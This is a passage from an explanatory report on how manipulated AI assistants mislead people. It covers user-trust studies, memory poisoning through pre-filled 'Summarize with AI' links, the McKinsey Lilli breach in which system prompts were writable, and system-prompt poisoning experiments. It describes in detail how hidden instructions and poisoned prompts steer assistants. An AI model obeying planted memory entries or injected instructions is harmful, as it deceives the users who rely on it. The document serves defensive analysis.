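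The paper's introduction says that "a positive trust miscalibration gap emerges", but by the paper's own formula the main result is slightly negative. Trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a gap of −0.06. The confusion may come from the regression, which gives +0.06 because it measures how much trust rises from wrong answers to correct ones. Positive gaps do appear in parts of the data, such as hard questions, medicine and business. The size of the main gap matters more than its sign, because it shows that people who went by the explanation could hardly tell correct answers from wrong ones. The gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the advantage of correct answers runs from −0.05 to 0.18 points.

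This result covers only some of the trials, and the reasons participants gave for their ratings determined which ones. Someone who recognises an error will probably cite her own knowledge as the reason for a low rating, which removes her trial from the explanation group. The remaining trials are mostly ones in which participants recognised no error. Across all trials, correct answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones, so participants did notice some difference. But individual ratings varied widely. By a rough calculation from the published spread, a randomly chosen correct answer would score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 56 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

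### Style, difficulty and repetition

Wrong answers were most persuasive when the explanation read like an expert's. In most subjects, participants trusted explanations more when they had citations and statistics, and when the tone was neutral rather than flattering or sympathetic. The combination with the largest gap, 0.91 points, used citations and statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis such as tables or bold type. Fan and colleagues conclude that a manipulated explanation persuades best when it doesn't look like persuasion. That would make the common advice to be suspicious of pushy or emotional messages fairly useless here.

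Their ranking of individual combinations is less reliable than the general pattern. If the researchers had spread the trials evenly across the 126 possible combinations of the four style elements, each would have had about 45 ratings of wrong answers and 15 of correct ones, and a gap of half a point could easily be chance. Explanations with equations or proofs, which they used only for mathematics and logic, take all ten of the lowest places but also five of the ten highest. Small samples tend to produce extremes at both ends.

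Difficulty had a clearer effect. On easy questions, participants trusted wrong answers 1.29 points less than correct ones. On medium questions the difference almost vanished, and on hard ones they trusted wrong answers slightly more. Fan and colleagues think that people defer to the explanation when they can't check the answer themselves. This seems right, and it is a problem for assistants at work, since people mostly ask about things they don't know. But it doesn't quite explain why people would trust wrong answers more than correct ones. Examiners write the wrong options in a multiple-choice test to look plausible, and on a hard question the correct option may look odd to a layperson.

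Education and age mattered somewhat. Participants with a bachelor's or master's degree marked wrong answers down by nearly 0.6 points, and those without a degree by about 0.2. The youngest group, aged 18 to 24, hardly distinguished between correct and wrong answers. The oldest group, aged 65 or older, distinguished best but had only five participants. The very few participants who strongly trusted AI at the start did better than any other group by the paper's own measure, trusting correct answers 1.17 points more than wrong ones, although the paper counts them among the most vulnerable.

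Participants became only slightly more suspicious after thirty wrong answers. Trust fell by about 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 points over the session, and the kind of answer given to one question had no measurable effect on trust in the next. When participants rated their general trust in AI before and after the session, 10.1 per cent moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral" and 10.9 per cent moved the other way. The researchers apparently never told participants which answers were wrong, so they had little to learn from. People who learn of an attack afterwards may react quite differently.

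Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell from 4.1 after one detected attack to about 2.0 after ten in a row, and rose to more than 5.8 after ten benign answers in a row. But they count an attack as detected whenever the participant gave a rating of 1 to 3. A person who rates ten answers in a row that low probably rates everything low, including the eleventh. The benign runs are presumably runs of high ratings, because only ten of the forty answers each participant saw were correct, and ten correct answers in a row would almost never happen by chance. The analysis therefore mostly separates distrustful participants from trusting ones, and is weak evidence of how anyone's trust changed.

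### How far the ratings carry

Participants reported an attitude and never had to act on an answer. Fan and colleagues define the rating as willingness to rely on the answer, but their sample question asked how much participants trusted the explanation. Someone might find an explanation clear and still not rely on the answer. The average ratings were also lukewarm, mostly between 3.7 and 5.1 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Participants were unsure about all the answers, so it would be wrong to say they fell for the wrong ones. When they had no knowledge of their own, they were about equally unsure of right and wrong answers.

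Participants also faced no consequences for trusting a wrong answer about the anatomy of the throat, whereas a purchasing officer about to sign a contract has a reason to ring the supplier and check. The survey page warned participants who left it, and the researchers excluded nine people who had left more than five times. This kept attention on the explanations, but it also discouraged the checking that a careful employee would normally do.

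The experiment also used an unrealistic share of wrong answers. Three in four were wrong, while a real attacker alters a few answers among many good ones. Participants who noticed several errors had good reason to doubt the rest, so trust in both good and bad answers is probably higher in ordinary use. It is hard to predict whether the gap between the two would grow or shrink. Fan and colleagues suggest that their estimates are a lower bound, because real users face time pressure and more persuasive interfaces. But real users can also look things up and ask a colleague, and they often know their own field better than an online volunteer knows medicine.

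### Staff who followed advice they doubted

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, observed what people did as well as asking how they felt. They told 15 people to imagine that a company had hired them to work from home and had sent them a laptop that nobody had set up. A chatbot advised them on five security tasks, which they carried out on a working copy of Windows. The participants, none of them security professionals, believed they were testing how useful the chatbot was.

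The first three tasks used a chatbot that generally gave sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give harmful advice, as an attacker might poison a model before a company installs it. It recommended passwords of three or four characters, opening two network ports that should stay closed, or running several antivirus programs at once. It also advised against encrypting the laptop or using an automatic screen lock. Its answers included reasons, such as the claim that modern practice no longer requires long passwords.

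Twelve of the 15 participants followed at least some of the bad advice, and eight of them followed all of it. According to the paper, participants used the incorrect advice to complete 16 of the 30 compromised tasks. These counts don't agree, because eight people following two pieces of bad advice and four following one would make 20, but both totals are more than half of the tasks.

Participants trusted the compromised chatbot less. Lit and colleagues classed 34 of 42 ratings of the good chatbot (81 per cent) as trusting, but only 11 of 28 ratings of the compromised one (39 per cent). This difference is much clearer than the one Fan and colleagues found, probably because a three-letter password contradicts advice most people have heard many times. Lit and colleagues also used participants' comments and actions to classify the middling ratings, so trust and behaviour aren't fully separate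 in these figures.

Several people acted on advice they distrusted. One, who had no experience with firewalls, followed the instructions but said they had "little confidence in their correctness". Another disliked AI in general and thought no chatbot could be relied on to help an average person secure a computer, but still opened the two ports. These participants relied on the chatbot because they had a task to finish and no better idea.

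The kind of advice mattered a great deal, and the bad advice that worked best fit what people already half believed. Most participants rejected the suggestion to switch off the screen lock because it is easy to picture a stranger using an unlocked laptop. More accepted the antivirus advice because a second line of defence sounds sensible, and one called it "a smart move".

Participants also judged the chatbot by whether its directions were accurate. They tended to trust it more if it sent them to the right menu in Windows, and less if a button wasn't where it said. One participant rated it higher after it advised switching off the screen lock than on the previous task, apparently because its directions to the setting were correct. Lee and See described how people infer a system's workings and purpose from its performance, and these participants did so from the part they could check. An attacker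 can easily exploit this by keeping all the harmless details accurate.

No participant reported suspecting the deception, including one who mentioned how easily someone could maliciously tamper with AI. This participant knew that running two antivirus programs was bad advice and ignored it, but still rated the chatbot 3 out of 5 because it had answered other questions well. People can thus reject advice without concluding that someone has altered the system, and their employer may never hear about it.

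The experiment was small, and its setting encouraged compliance. The task descriptions included instructions to act on the chatbot's advice, and participants had no internet access and nothing of their own on the laptop. The bad advice always came last, after three tasks that might have built trust or tired people out. Lit and colleagues answer that employees who have to use a company chatbot are under similar pressure. That is a fair point, but most employees can still search the web or ask the IT department.

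### Developers who knew what to look for

Software developers might do better, since reviewing other people's code is part of their job. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them work with an AI coding assistant, Google's Gemini CLI. Nobody had tampered with the assistant, so the study measures whether experts catch ordinary flaws. That should be a reasonable guide to whether they would catch planted flaws of the same kind.

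None of the 14 mentioned security in their first instruction to the assistant, although they had just spent part of an hour talking about it. (One passage in the paper gives the number as 12.) Only two caught security problems that weren't pointed out in the task. The others either didn't review the code for security or said they were satisfied with code that still had security flaws.

One of the two developers had asked for a function that lets users update their profiles. The assistant's code took the user's identity from the request and never checked who was logged in, so anyone could have changed anyone else's profile. She noticed the flaw at once, though she had less experience than several developers who missed such flaws. The other developer fixed his bug and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. It replied that attackers might overload the service, which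 he hadn't thought of.

Asking a compromised assistant whether any concerns remain wouldn't help, since it could say there are none. Bappy and colleagues recommend that coding tools automatically review their code for security. That would help with ordinary mistakes, but a separate system would have to do the review to guard against an attacker.

Neither years of experience nor whether developers had learned to program before or after AI assistants became common predicted who noticed the flaws, but with 14 people the study could have missed even a large effect of either. Most developers rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10, and some said they treated the assistant like a junior colleague whose work needs checking. Even so, the developers didn't always check its work. One admitted that in his real job he wouldn't have been satisfied with the code he accepted in the session, so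 the lack of stakes probably explains some of the result.

An attacker who manipulated a coding assistant into leaving out identity checks would also be hard to detect. Ordinary assistants omit these checks often enough that a developer who found one missing would assume it was a routine mistake and fix the line. She would have no reason to report an attack, and the assistant would keep leaving the check out of other people's code.

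### Telling good answers from bad

Suppose a company's assistant gives 1,000 answers in a month. An attacker has manipulated 20 of them, and the other 980 are correct. Staff accept 80 per cent of the correct answers and 78 per cent of the manipulated ones. These numbers are invented, but the small difference between the two acceptance rates resembles what Fan and colleagues found when people relied on explanations. In this example, the company can try to make staff more willing to use the assistant, which would raise both rates by ten points, or help them recognise manipulated answers, which would halve the acceptance rate for those answers only.

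| | Correct answers accepted | Manipulated answers accepted | Manipulated share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 784 | 15.6 | 1.95% |
| Both rates ten points higher | 882 | 17.6 | 1.96% |
| Second rate halved to 39% | 784 | 7.8 | 0.99% |

Of a thousand answers, 2 per cent of them manipulated, staff at first reject about 200. These include 196 correct answers and only four or five manipulated ones, so the answers staff accept are almost as contaminated as the full thousand. If staff accepted both kinds of answer more often, the company would use 98 more correct answers and two more manipulated ones. This is worth doing if a manipulated answer does less than 49 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Halving the share of manipulated answers that staff accept would prevent half of the harm without losing any of the correct answers they already accept.

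The first policy gives the company 98 more correct answers than the second, but also 9.8 more manipulated ones. It is better only if a manipulated answer does less than ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That may be true for restaurant tips, but it probably isn't for supplier contracts and firewall settings, since one bad contract can cost more than many useful summaries save.

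The same arithmetic applies to training that makes staff more suspicious of all answers. If a course lowers their acceptance of both correct and manipulated answers by ten points, they reject 98 more correct answers to avoid two manipulated ones. So a company shouldn't judge its training by whether staff say they trust AI more or less afterwards. Its exercises with planted wrong answers should also record how many correct answers staff accept, and should preferably plant far fewer wrong ones than Fan and colleagues did.

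Better recognition would also make complaints more useful. At the start, only about 2 per cent of the rejected answers are manipulated, so an investigator would have to read some 200 of them to find four. Halving the second rate raises the number of manipulated answers to about 12 of the 208 rejected, or nearly 6 per cent. The investigator would still have a lot to read, but could more easily see a pattern, such as the same supplier appearing repeatedly.

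Participants in Lit and colleagues' experiment trusted 81 per cent of the good advice and 39 per cent of the bad, which is very close to the third row of the table. But they acted on more than half of the bad advice. The acceptance rate in this calculation therefore has to be the share of advice people act on, rather than the share they trust. Staff who spot a bad answer also need another way to finish the job, such as a person they can ring.

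It is less clear what would help people recognise bad answers. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment in which security prompts and warnings made developers use less insecure AI-written code, whereas in the *Are You Sure?* study warnings often increased trust. This may depend on how specific the warning is, since a developer can act on a note about a weak encryption method but not on a reminder that AI makes mistakes. Researchers have also proposed other measures, which they did not test. Lit and colleagues suggest displaying advice separately from step-by-step directions, so that accurate directions don't make bad advice seem credible, and linking each answer to the company's own policy documents. Fan and colleagues want the software to check citations and figures and mark those it can't verify.

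Links to company policy would probably have kept the new hire from using a three-letter password, as long as the attacker hadn't altered the policy documents too. They would have helped the purchasing officer less, because her company has no policy on which packaging supplier is best, and a verified citation would only have led her to the supplier's own website.

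## Hidden instructions in Summarize with AI links

The packaging supplier's hidden text changed one answer, but real companies have tried to influence assistants well beyond a single answer. On 10 February 2026, Microsoft reported that businesses were publishing "Summarize with AI" buttons containing hidden instructions for the reader's assistant to remember the business as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning. It is a commercial form of memory poisoning, which means planting false entries in an assistant's stored memory.

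### How a link reaches an assistant's memory

Most major assistants allow a web link to open a new conversation with a request already filled in. This has legitimate uses, such as sharing a good question with a colleague. Whoever makes the link writes the request, but the assistant receives it as if the user had typed it.

Suppose a reader clicks a "Summarize with AI" button under an article about event planning. Her AI assistant opens with a pre-filled request to summarise the article and to remember the company that published it as the leading platform for planning events. She gets her summary, but if the assistant also follows the second instruction, it saves an entry about the company to its memory.

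Weeks later she asks which firm should organise a conference. The assistant's software looks up what it has stored about her and gives it to the model with the question. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a study of attacks through social media posts, explains that the model receives this material as trusted context, so a planted entry can influence the answer whenever it is retrieved. She doesn't have to mention the company or revisit its website.

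The delay also makes the attack hard to test for, because a tester who clicked the event company's button and read only the next answer would find a good summary. University of Calgary researchers simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents with memory, and one of the researchers described the results in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. Some attacks looked like normal behaviour through much of the interaction and escaped checks that examined one step at a time.

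### What Microsoft found

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct requests that tried to plant promotional content in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, law and software. One of the businesses sold security products. The researchers counted distinct texts, so the figure doesn't measure how many people received the links. It also excludes buttons whose links didn't appear in the reviewed email, so more companies were probably doing this.

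Most of the published examples added a short clause to an ordinary request for a summary. The most aggressive requests contained complete marketing copy, including product features and selling points. Several examples promoted health or financial sites, and one promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known website. Microsoft also noted that some of the sites have comment sections or forums. An assistant that trusts the whole site might give extra weight to a stranger's comment, though Microsoft did not report any cases of this.

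Ready-made tools helped the companies. In June 2025, Metehan Yesilyurt, a marketer who was losing visitors from Google, published a method called CiteMET. In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, Yesilyurt (2025) described it as "SEO for AI memory". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting a website to appear high in search results. He gave away a link generator and a website plugin, and suggested that retailers use the buttons before Black Friday so that customers' assistants would already have their brand in memory. He wrote that "Nobody's using them… *yet*", but three days later, in *CiteMET Method Part 2*, Yesilyurt (2025) claimed that hundreds of people had responded and that teams had started testing.

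Yesilyurt showed screenshots of traffic from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity as evidence that the method worked. Such traffic could grow just because readers used the buttons to get summaries, so it isn't evidence that a stored memory changed any later answer. He admitted that the method wasn't working for people on the free version of ChatGPT, though he promised a solution.

Some accounts of Microsoft's findings got the numbers wrong. The summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, which an AI system wrote for the organisation's incident monitor, refers to "over 50 companies", giving the number of prompts as the number of companies. Microsoft's report gives 31 companies throughout, though its count of prompts varies slightly, from "over 50 unique prompts" at the start to 50 in the detailed account. Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button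 might be manipulating you* (2026) has both figures right.

### What happened after the click

Microsoft's evidence gets weaker at each step from the published link to a harmed customer.

| Step | What Microsoft reported |
|---|---|
| A company publishes a link | 50 distinct requests from 31 companies |
| Somebody clicks it | No figures |
| The assistant saves the entry | Success varied by assistant and over time; one illustration with a fictional website |
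| The entry changes a later answer | No measured cases |
| Somebody is harmed by the answer | Invented examples only |

In one of the invented examples, a finance chief who has forgotten a button she clicked weeks earlier asks an assistant to compare cloud providers, then commits millions to a fictional firm called Relecloud. In another, a small business puts its reserves into cryptocurrency and fails. Microsoft followed the Relecloud story with "This isn't a thought experiment." The attempts to plant memories are real, but the contract is invented. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for online marketers, later opened an article by telling the Relecloud story as fact.

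The OECD's monitor classed the case as an incident, with harm "realized", because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts. But an attempt isn't itself harm, because an assistant may ignore the request. The case is only a hazard by the standard the monitor applied to OpenAI's Atlas browser.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells the security software that its report recommends for finding these links. It also sells Copilot, one of the assistants the links can target, so it has reason to emphasise Copilot's defences. It said that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Companies that use Microsoft's software can at least check for themselves whether they have received such links and which employees clicked them, because Microsoft published the searches for doing so.

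### Marketers and criminals

Nine months after Microsoft called the technique "already widespread", David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, said that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly and that it has mainly been demonstrated by researchers (O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*).

The two assessments are compatible if "attackers" means criminals and spies. Microsoft found marketers, and wrote that it had found no hackers or scammers. But "widespread" is a strong word for 31 companies when Microsoft didn't publish how many links it reviewed. The evidence supports the narrower claim that ordinary businesses in many industries have tried to plant memories, with unknown success.

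Researchers have shown that more dangerous versions are possible. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes isolated tests in which a single email planted a false memory and the agent's reply didn't mention it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covers MINJA, an attack that requires only typing ordinary questions into the system. Its developers planted records in more than 95 per cent of attempts and achieved the intended effect in more than 70 per cent. According to TechRadar, a later paper noted that they had worked under idealised conditions, and how well such attacks work in real deployments remains understudied.

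A criminal could use the marketers' trick for fraud with little change. The security firm Forcepoint imagines an assistant reading a page about travel disruption, where hidden text names an agency as the official provider for emergency bookings. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant tells her to contact that agency. For now, companies are more likely to encounter the promotional version, because a marketer can install a plugin and may not think of it as an attack.

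### Where marketing ends

Yesilyurt, the developer of CiteMET, doesn't accept that his method is an attack. He told de Wet (2026), in *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, that he never intended the word "remember" to be coercive. He had already argued that every website a search engine has indexed feeds language models, and that his buttons only let a company control how it is introduced. Schneier (2026), in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, called the practice a form of "LLM optimization", similar to SEO, and predicted that it would become big business.

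Search Engine Journal distinguishes three ways a company might try to influence an assistant. "Grounding" means publishing evidence that an assistant can inspect, including the product's limits. "Shaping" is visible but slanted, and "poisoning" is hidden, persistent and done without the user's consent. The article's example of slanted material is a set of "best ecommerce platform" lists on Shopify's website that all put Shopify first. ChatGPT reportedly then recommended Shopify and cited the lists as evidence.

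The instructions in Summarize buttons are meant to persist, but they are only partly hidden. Users can see the full address by holding the pointer over the button, and the request appears in the assistant's input field after the click. However, few people will read a long web address, and those who want a quick summary have little reason to check a request they think they understand.

The lack of consent is the strongest reason to call these links an attack. The user agreed to a summary, and the company used her click to change how the assistant would answer other questions. The links also differ from indexed websites, to which Yesilyurt compares them. A model can treat a web page as a company's claim about itself, but the button makes the claim look like the user's instruction. Many of the buttons he proposed contain only a request for a summary or a comparison with rival products, which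 is fine. A simple test for the others is whether the company would print the whole request on the button. A label such as "Summarize this article and tell my assistant to trust us" would be honest, but it would probably get fewer clicks.

Slanted material is harder to judge. Shopify's lists are public and nobody tampered with the assistant that relied on them, but a shopper who chooses the wrong platform is harmed just the same. Some marketers go further and publish pages of "AI instructions" that describe how a model should present their company. Such a page becomes prompt injection once it includes a command to recommend the company.

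On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover AI-generated answers in Google Search, without adding new rules, according to PPC Land (2026). The features covered include AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, and AI Mode, a conversational form of search, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google now counts attempts to manipulate these answers as spam and may rank an offending site lower or remove it from results.

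The policy closely fits the packaging supplier's case, because Google's first example of hidden text is white text on a white background. It fits the Summarize buttons less well, because Google's examples of banned "misleading functionality" are sites that don't provide what they promise, and these buttons do provide a summary. The policy also covers only answers in Google Search, so it doesn't apply when a company plants a memory in somebody's Copilot or ChatGPT, although Yesilyurt's targets did include Google's AI Mode.

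Enforcement is difficult even within Google Search. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) discusses a Cornell Tech preprint in which every defence tested had drawbacks. The threat of a penalty may still work well against companies that hide instructions in these links, because a real business that depends on search traffic has more to lose than a criminal who can abandon a website and set up another. Microsoft's published examples leave out the companies' names, so the report itself did not lose them any customers.

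### Filters and the source of a request

Microsoft lists four protections in its assistants: filtering known prompt injection patterns, distinguishing a user's instructions from outside content, letting users see and control stored memories, and continuously monitoring for new attacks. It doesn't report how many attempts each one stops.

Microsoft advises security teams to search email, chat messages and click records for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" and "trusted source". All 50 requests included such wording, but partly because the researchers were looking for attempts to influence memory. The search works best against careless attackers, since a marketer who knows the list can express the same idea in other words. It can also flag innocent links, such as a shared request that asks an assistant to cite its sources. It is still worth running because it can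 identify employees who clicked and may need to check their assistants.

Separating instructions from content helps protect against text hidden in a web page, though it can't stop every attack. But a Summarize link sends the whole request as the user's message, so an assistant that follows only its user's instructions may still save the entry. To distinguish such a request from one the user typed, the software would have to record that the text came from a link.

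An assistant that knew this could refuse to save anything a pre-filled request told it to remember unless the user confirmed it. That would follow the rule David C favours for limiting a model's powers, since the author of a link has no right to change a stranger's memory settings. Honest users would lose very little, since they could still type a request to remember a company themselves.

### Whether users can check what an assistant remembers

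Microsoft advises users to open their assistant's list of memories and delete any they don't remember creating. But users never explicitly asked for most of the memories on a normal list. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT users had donated to research. Only 84 of them, or 4 per cent, followed an explicit request to remember something, and ChatGPT created the rest without one. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) similarly found that 4.64 per cent of 7,051 memory updates came from a direct command.

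The 2,050 entries belonged to 65 people, an average of about 32 each. On average, only one or two of each person's entries followed a request. A user who took Microsoft's advice literally would delete nearly everything, including the entries that make the assistant useful. If she instead kept the entries that looked plausible, she might well keep the planted one.

Dash and colleagues identified explicit requests by searching users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save". A Summarize link puts such a word into what looks like the user's message, so their method would probably have counted a planted entry as one the user had requested. This does little harm to their study, but it means the conversation record alone may not show whether the user or a marketer wrote the request.

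A more useful check would be to look for any company, website or product that the assistant has been told to trust. Dash and colleagues found that 84 per cent of entries were based directly on what users had told ChatGPT, so a user should recognise most of them as facts about her own life. Praise for a cloud provider would stand out if she has no opinion on cloud providers, but a purchasing officer whose assistant has stored notes on dozens of suppliers would find it harder to spot.

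Even a careful user can't fully inspect an assistant's memory. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) points out that assistants which show their memory at all show only its contents at one moment, so users can't see what the system discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry. Memory can also affect answers in ways that surprise experts, even when nobody has attacked the assistant. In 2025, Willison had to repeat an experiment with ChatGPT after realising that it had his location from earlier chats, and he complained of conditions that could "invisibly affect the output".

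In June 2026 OpenAI made ChatGPT's memory more useful and probably harder to inspect. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that draws on many conversations and continually rewrites what ChatGPT stores about the user. The user can read a summary, correct or dismiss details in it, and ask the model for more. A planted sentence might disappear during these updates, or it might blend into a general preference that no longer resembles the original request. OpenAI tested whether the new system carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays current as time passes, but these tests don't measure resistance to planted memories. A system that is better at following stored preferences could also be better at following false ones.

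Forcepoint proposes recording where each memory entry came from and whether the user confirmed it. As TechRadar describes the plan, the software would give every entry a risk score. Wording meant to shape future behaviour or the sudden appearance of an unfamiliar vendor would raise the score. An entry that contradicted an existing one would wait for the user's approval. TechRadar objects that agents would still treat any entry that passed these checks as their own experience, and notes that many users never look at their settings.

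Asking users to approve a memory when it is saved is more promising than asking them to inspect it months later, because they still know which button they just clicked. But asking about every memory would soon cause consent fatigue. The assistant should save ordinary facts, such as a preference for short answers, without asking, and seek approval only for entries that favour a business or affect money, health or security. For a major purchase, a company can also avoid using stored memories. Microsoft 365 Copilot lets users switch memory off, and an assistant comparing suppliers from documents the buyer has chosen has little need to remember what the buyer read last month.

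## Rewritable instructions in McKinsey's internal assistant

Changing an assistant's system prompt can affect everyone who uses it, whereas a planted memory usually misleads one person. In March 2026 a security firm reported that an outsider could have rewritten the system prompts of Lilli, the assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. There are no reports that anyone did. But McKinsey's public response addressed stolen data, not whether the advice its consultants had been getting was unaltered.

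### What CodeWall reported

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023. It uses the firm's own research to answer consultants' questions and cites its sources, as McKinsey's then technology chief told The Stack, a technology news site. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, over 70 per cent of the firm's more than 43,000 employees had adopted Lilli, which handled more than 500,000 prompts a month.

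On 28 February 2026, an AI agent from CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, found that parts of Lilli's web software accepted requests without a login. The agent had no password or inside information. One of those parts had a SQL injection flaw, the database weakness that David C contrasted with prompt injection. CodeWall claims that within two hours the agent could read and change the live service's entire database. An attacker could therefore have taken control of this AI system through an ordinary, preventable web flaw, without tricking the model.

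CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The next day, McKinsey closed the unprotected entry points and took its development environment offline. CodeWall published its account on 9 March.

The same database held Lilli's system prompts, which set how it answered questions, how it cited sources and what it refused to do. CodeWall pointed out that an intruder could have rewritten them with one database command, without a new software release that someone might review. If an intruder had added a line telling Lilli to play down the risks of buying companies in a certain industry, every consultant who asked about such a purchase would have received slanted advice with the usual kind of citations. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11, told The Stack that this made the flaw a "trust poisoning vector" as well as a data breach.

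CodeWall doesn't claim to have altered any prompt. *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026* (Choda, 2026) reviewed the public sources and found no report that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

### How good the evidence is

CodeWall had a product to sell and ended its post by inviting readers to book a call. Its founder, Paul Price, was also its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. CodeWall emphasised that the agent had chosen McKinsey as a target by itself, but Price told The Stack that he had asked a model to find high-profile organisations that publish rules for reporting security flaws. He also said that McKinsey had proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, but it did not necessarily confirm them.

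McKinsey confirmed that the vulnerability existed, but the scale of the incident is less certain. CodeWall reported 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts, but Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, objected that it had published no screenshots or other proof. The numbers might describe records that the agent retrieved or just rows that it counted. Kiledjian thought the flaw was credible, the method plausible and the danger to the prompts real, but wrote that CodeWall had given too little technical detail to support its claim of full access within two hours. Michael D'Angelo of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, reached a similar view in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, writing that the public record supports the general account of the incident but not every figure.

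A rough calculation gives some reason for caution about the figure of 46.5 million messages. At 500,000 prompts a month, with one reply to each, Lilli would take almost four years to reach that total, but it had existed for at most 38 months. The prompt figure is a minimum, so heavier use could explain the difference, and the database may also count other things as messages.

Some reports of the hack went beyond CodeWall's evidence. CodeWall's evidence for the 728,000 files was a list of file names and download addresses. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files were stored separately and were "never at risk". The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* nevertheless counts 728,000 files among the data the agent extracted. Commentators also refer to 95 writable system prompts, but CodeWall's figure was 95 "configs", which included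 model settings as well as prompts.

These counts matter a great deal for confidentiality but less for the integrity of Lilli's advice, because an intruder who could rewrite one widely used prompt could corrupt that advice without reading any messages. The evidence that CodeWall could change the prompts is thin. CodeWall is the only public source for the claim, and it sensibly didn't prove it by changing one. McKinsey has neither confirmed nor denied the claim in its public statement.

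### What a rewritten prompt can do

Experiments give some idea of how much damage an altered system prompt could cause. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, tested the attack on two OpenAI models and three DeepSeek models. They define it as follows:

∃ sᵖ, X such that ∀ xᵢ ∈ X, f_M(sᵖ, xᵢ) ≠ f_M(sᵗ, xᵢ)

Here sᵗ is the original system prompt, sᵖ is the poisoned one, X is a non-empty set of user requests, and f_M(s, x) is the answer that model M gives to request x under system prompt s. This means the attacker has found a prompt that changes the model's answer to every request in some set. The definition doesn't require the new answers to be worse, so it also covers a harmless change of tone.

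The simplest attack added a blunt instruction, and it worked on every model and task tested. When the system prompt included a statement that the code under review contained no vulnerabilities, models missed flaws they had previously found. A subtler attack used worked examples with correct conclusions but faulty reasoning. In one example, the reason given for 9.8 being greater than 9.7 was that 8 is greater than 7. A model that copies this method will conclude that 7.18 is greater than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8. A manager who checked only the examples' answers would approve the prompt.

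The faulty reasoning had less effect on some models. Large models trained to reason step by step sometimes detected the inconsistency and hesitated, while a smaller one often failed to follow the bad example. Users could do little to protect themselves. Asking the model to think step by step didn't help, and in the number task only a detailed description of the correct method prevented the error, which is of little use to a consultant who needs the assistant to supply the method.

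Guo and Cai graded each attack as highly, partly or not effective but gave no success rates. The models they used are now old, and newer ones may well resist crude instructions better. But a model that followed its system prompt less readily would also be less useful to honest operators.

Another experiment, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025), tested how people respond to a chatbot with a malicious system prompt. It randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that differed in their system prompt and underlying model. One prompt was ordinary, and the other three told the chatbot to collect personal information by simply asking, by helping first and then asking, or by offering sympathy and reassurance along the way.

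All three malicious prompts drew out more personal information than the ordinary one. The sympathetic chatbot collected less than the two blunter ones, but participants trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot; the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also lied to it less often than to the blunter ones. The researchers checked a sample of participants who admitted giving false details and confirmed 40 cases. Of these, 33 had talked to one of the blunter chatbots and four to the sympathetic one.

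The participants were paid volunteers having a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so the result may not carry over to a tool that people use every day. Still, it suggests that an intruder could also use a tampered internal assistant to draw confidential information out of employees. Consultants already discuss confidential work with Lilli, and a question such as "which client is this for?" would sound like an attempt to help. The intruder would still need a way to collect the replies, such as access to the chat database.

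### What a response to data theft leaves out

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (11 March 2026) reported that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The finding is carefully worded, and clients needed to hear it.

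The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) turned McKinsey's finding of "no evidence" into a claim that no client data was compromised. The strength of the original finding depends on what records McKinsey kept and how long the investigators had to read them. McKinsey had already given the same finding to another news site, The Register, on 9 March, eight days after CodeWall's first email. Kiledjian considered the time between discovery and publication short for a complete investigation, which would have to establish whether anyone else had used the flaw earlier. Price claimed that McKinsey's own tests had missed the flaw for more than two years.

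McKinsey didn't say in its statement whether Lilli's prompts, documents and settings were intact. The investigators may have checked them and found nothing wrong. But a consultant who had relied on Lilli for two years couldn't tell from the statement whether Lilli's instructions had stayed the same, and neither could her clients.

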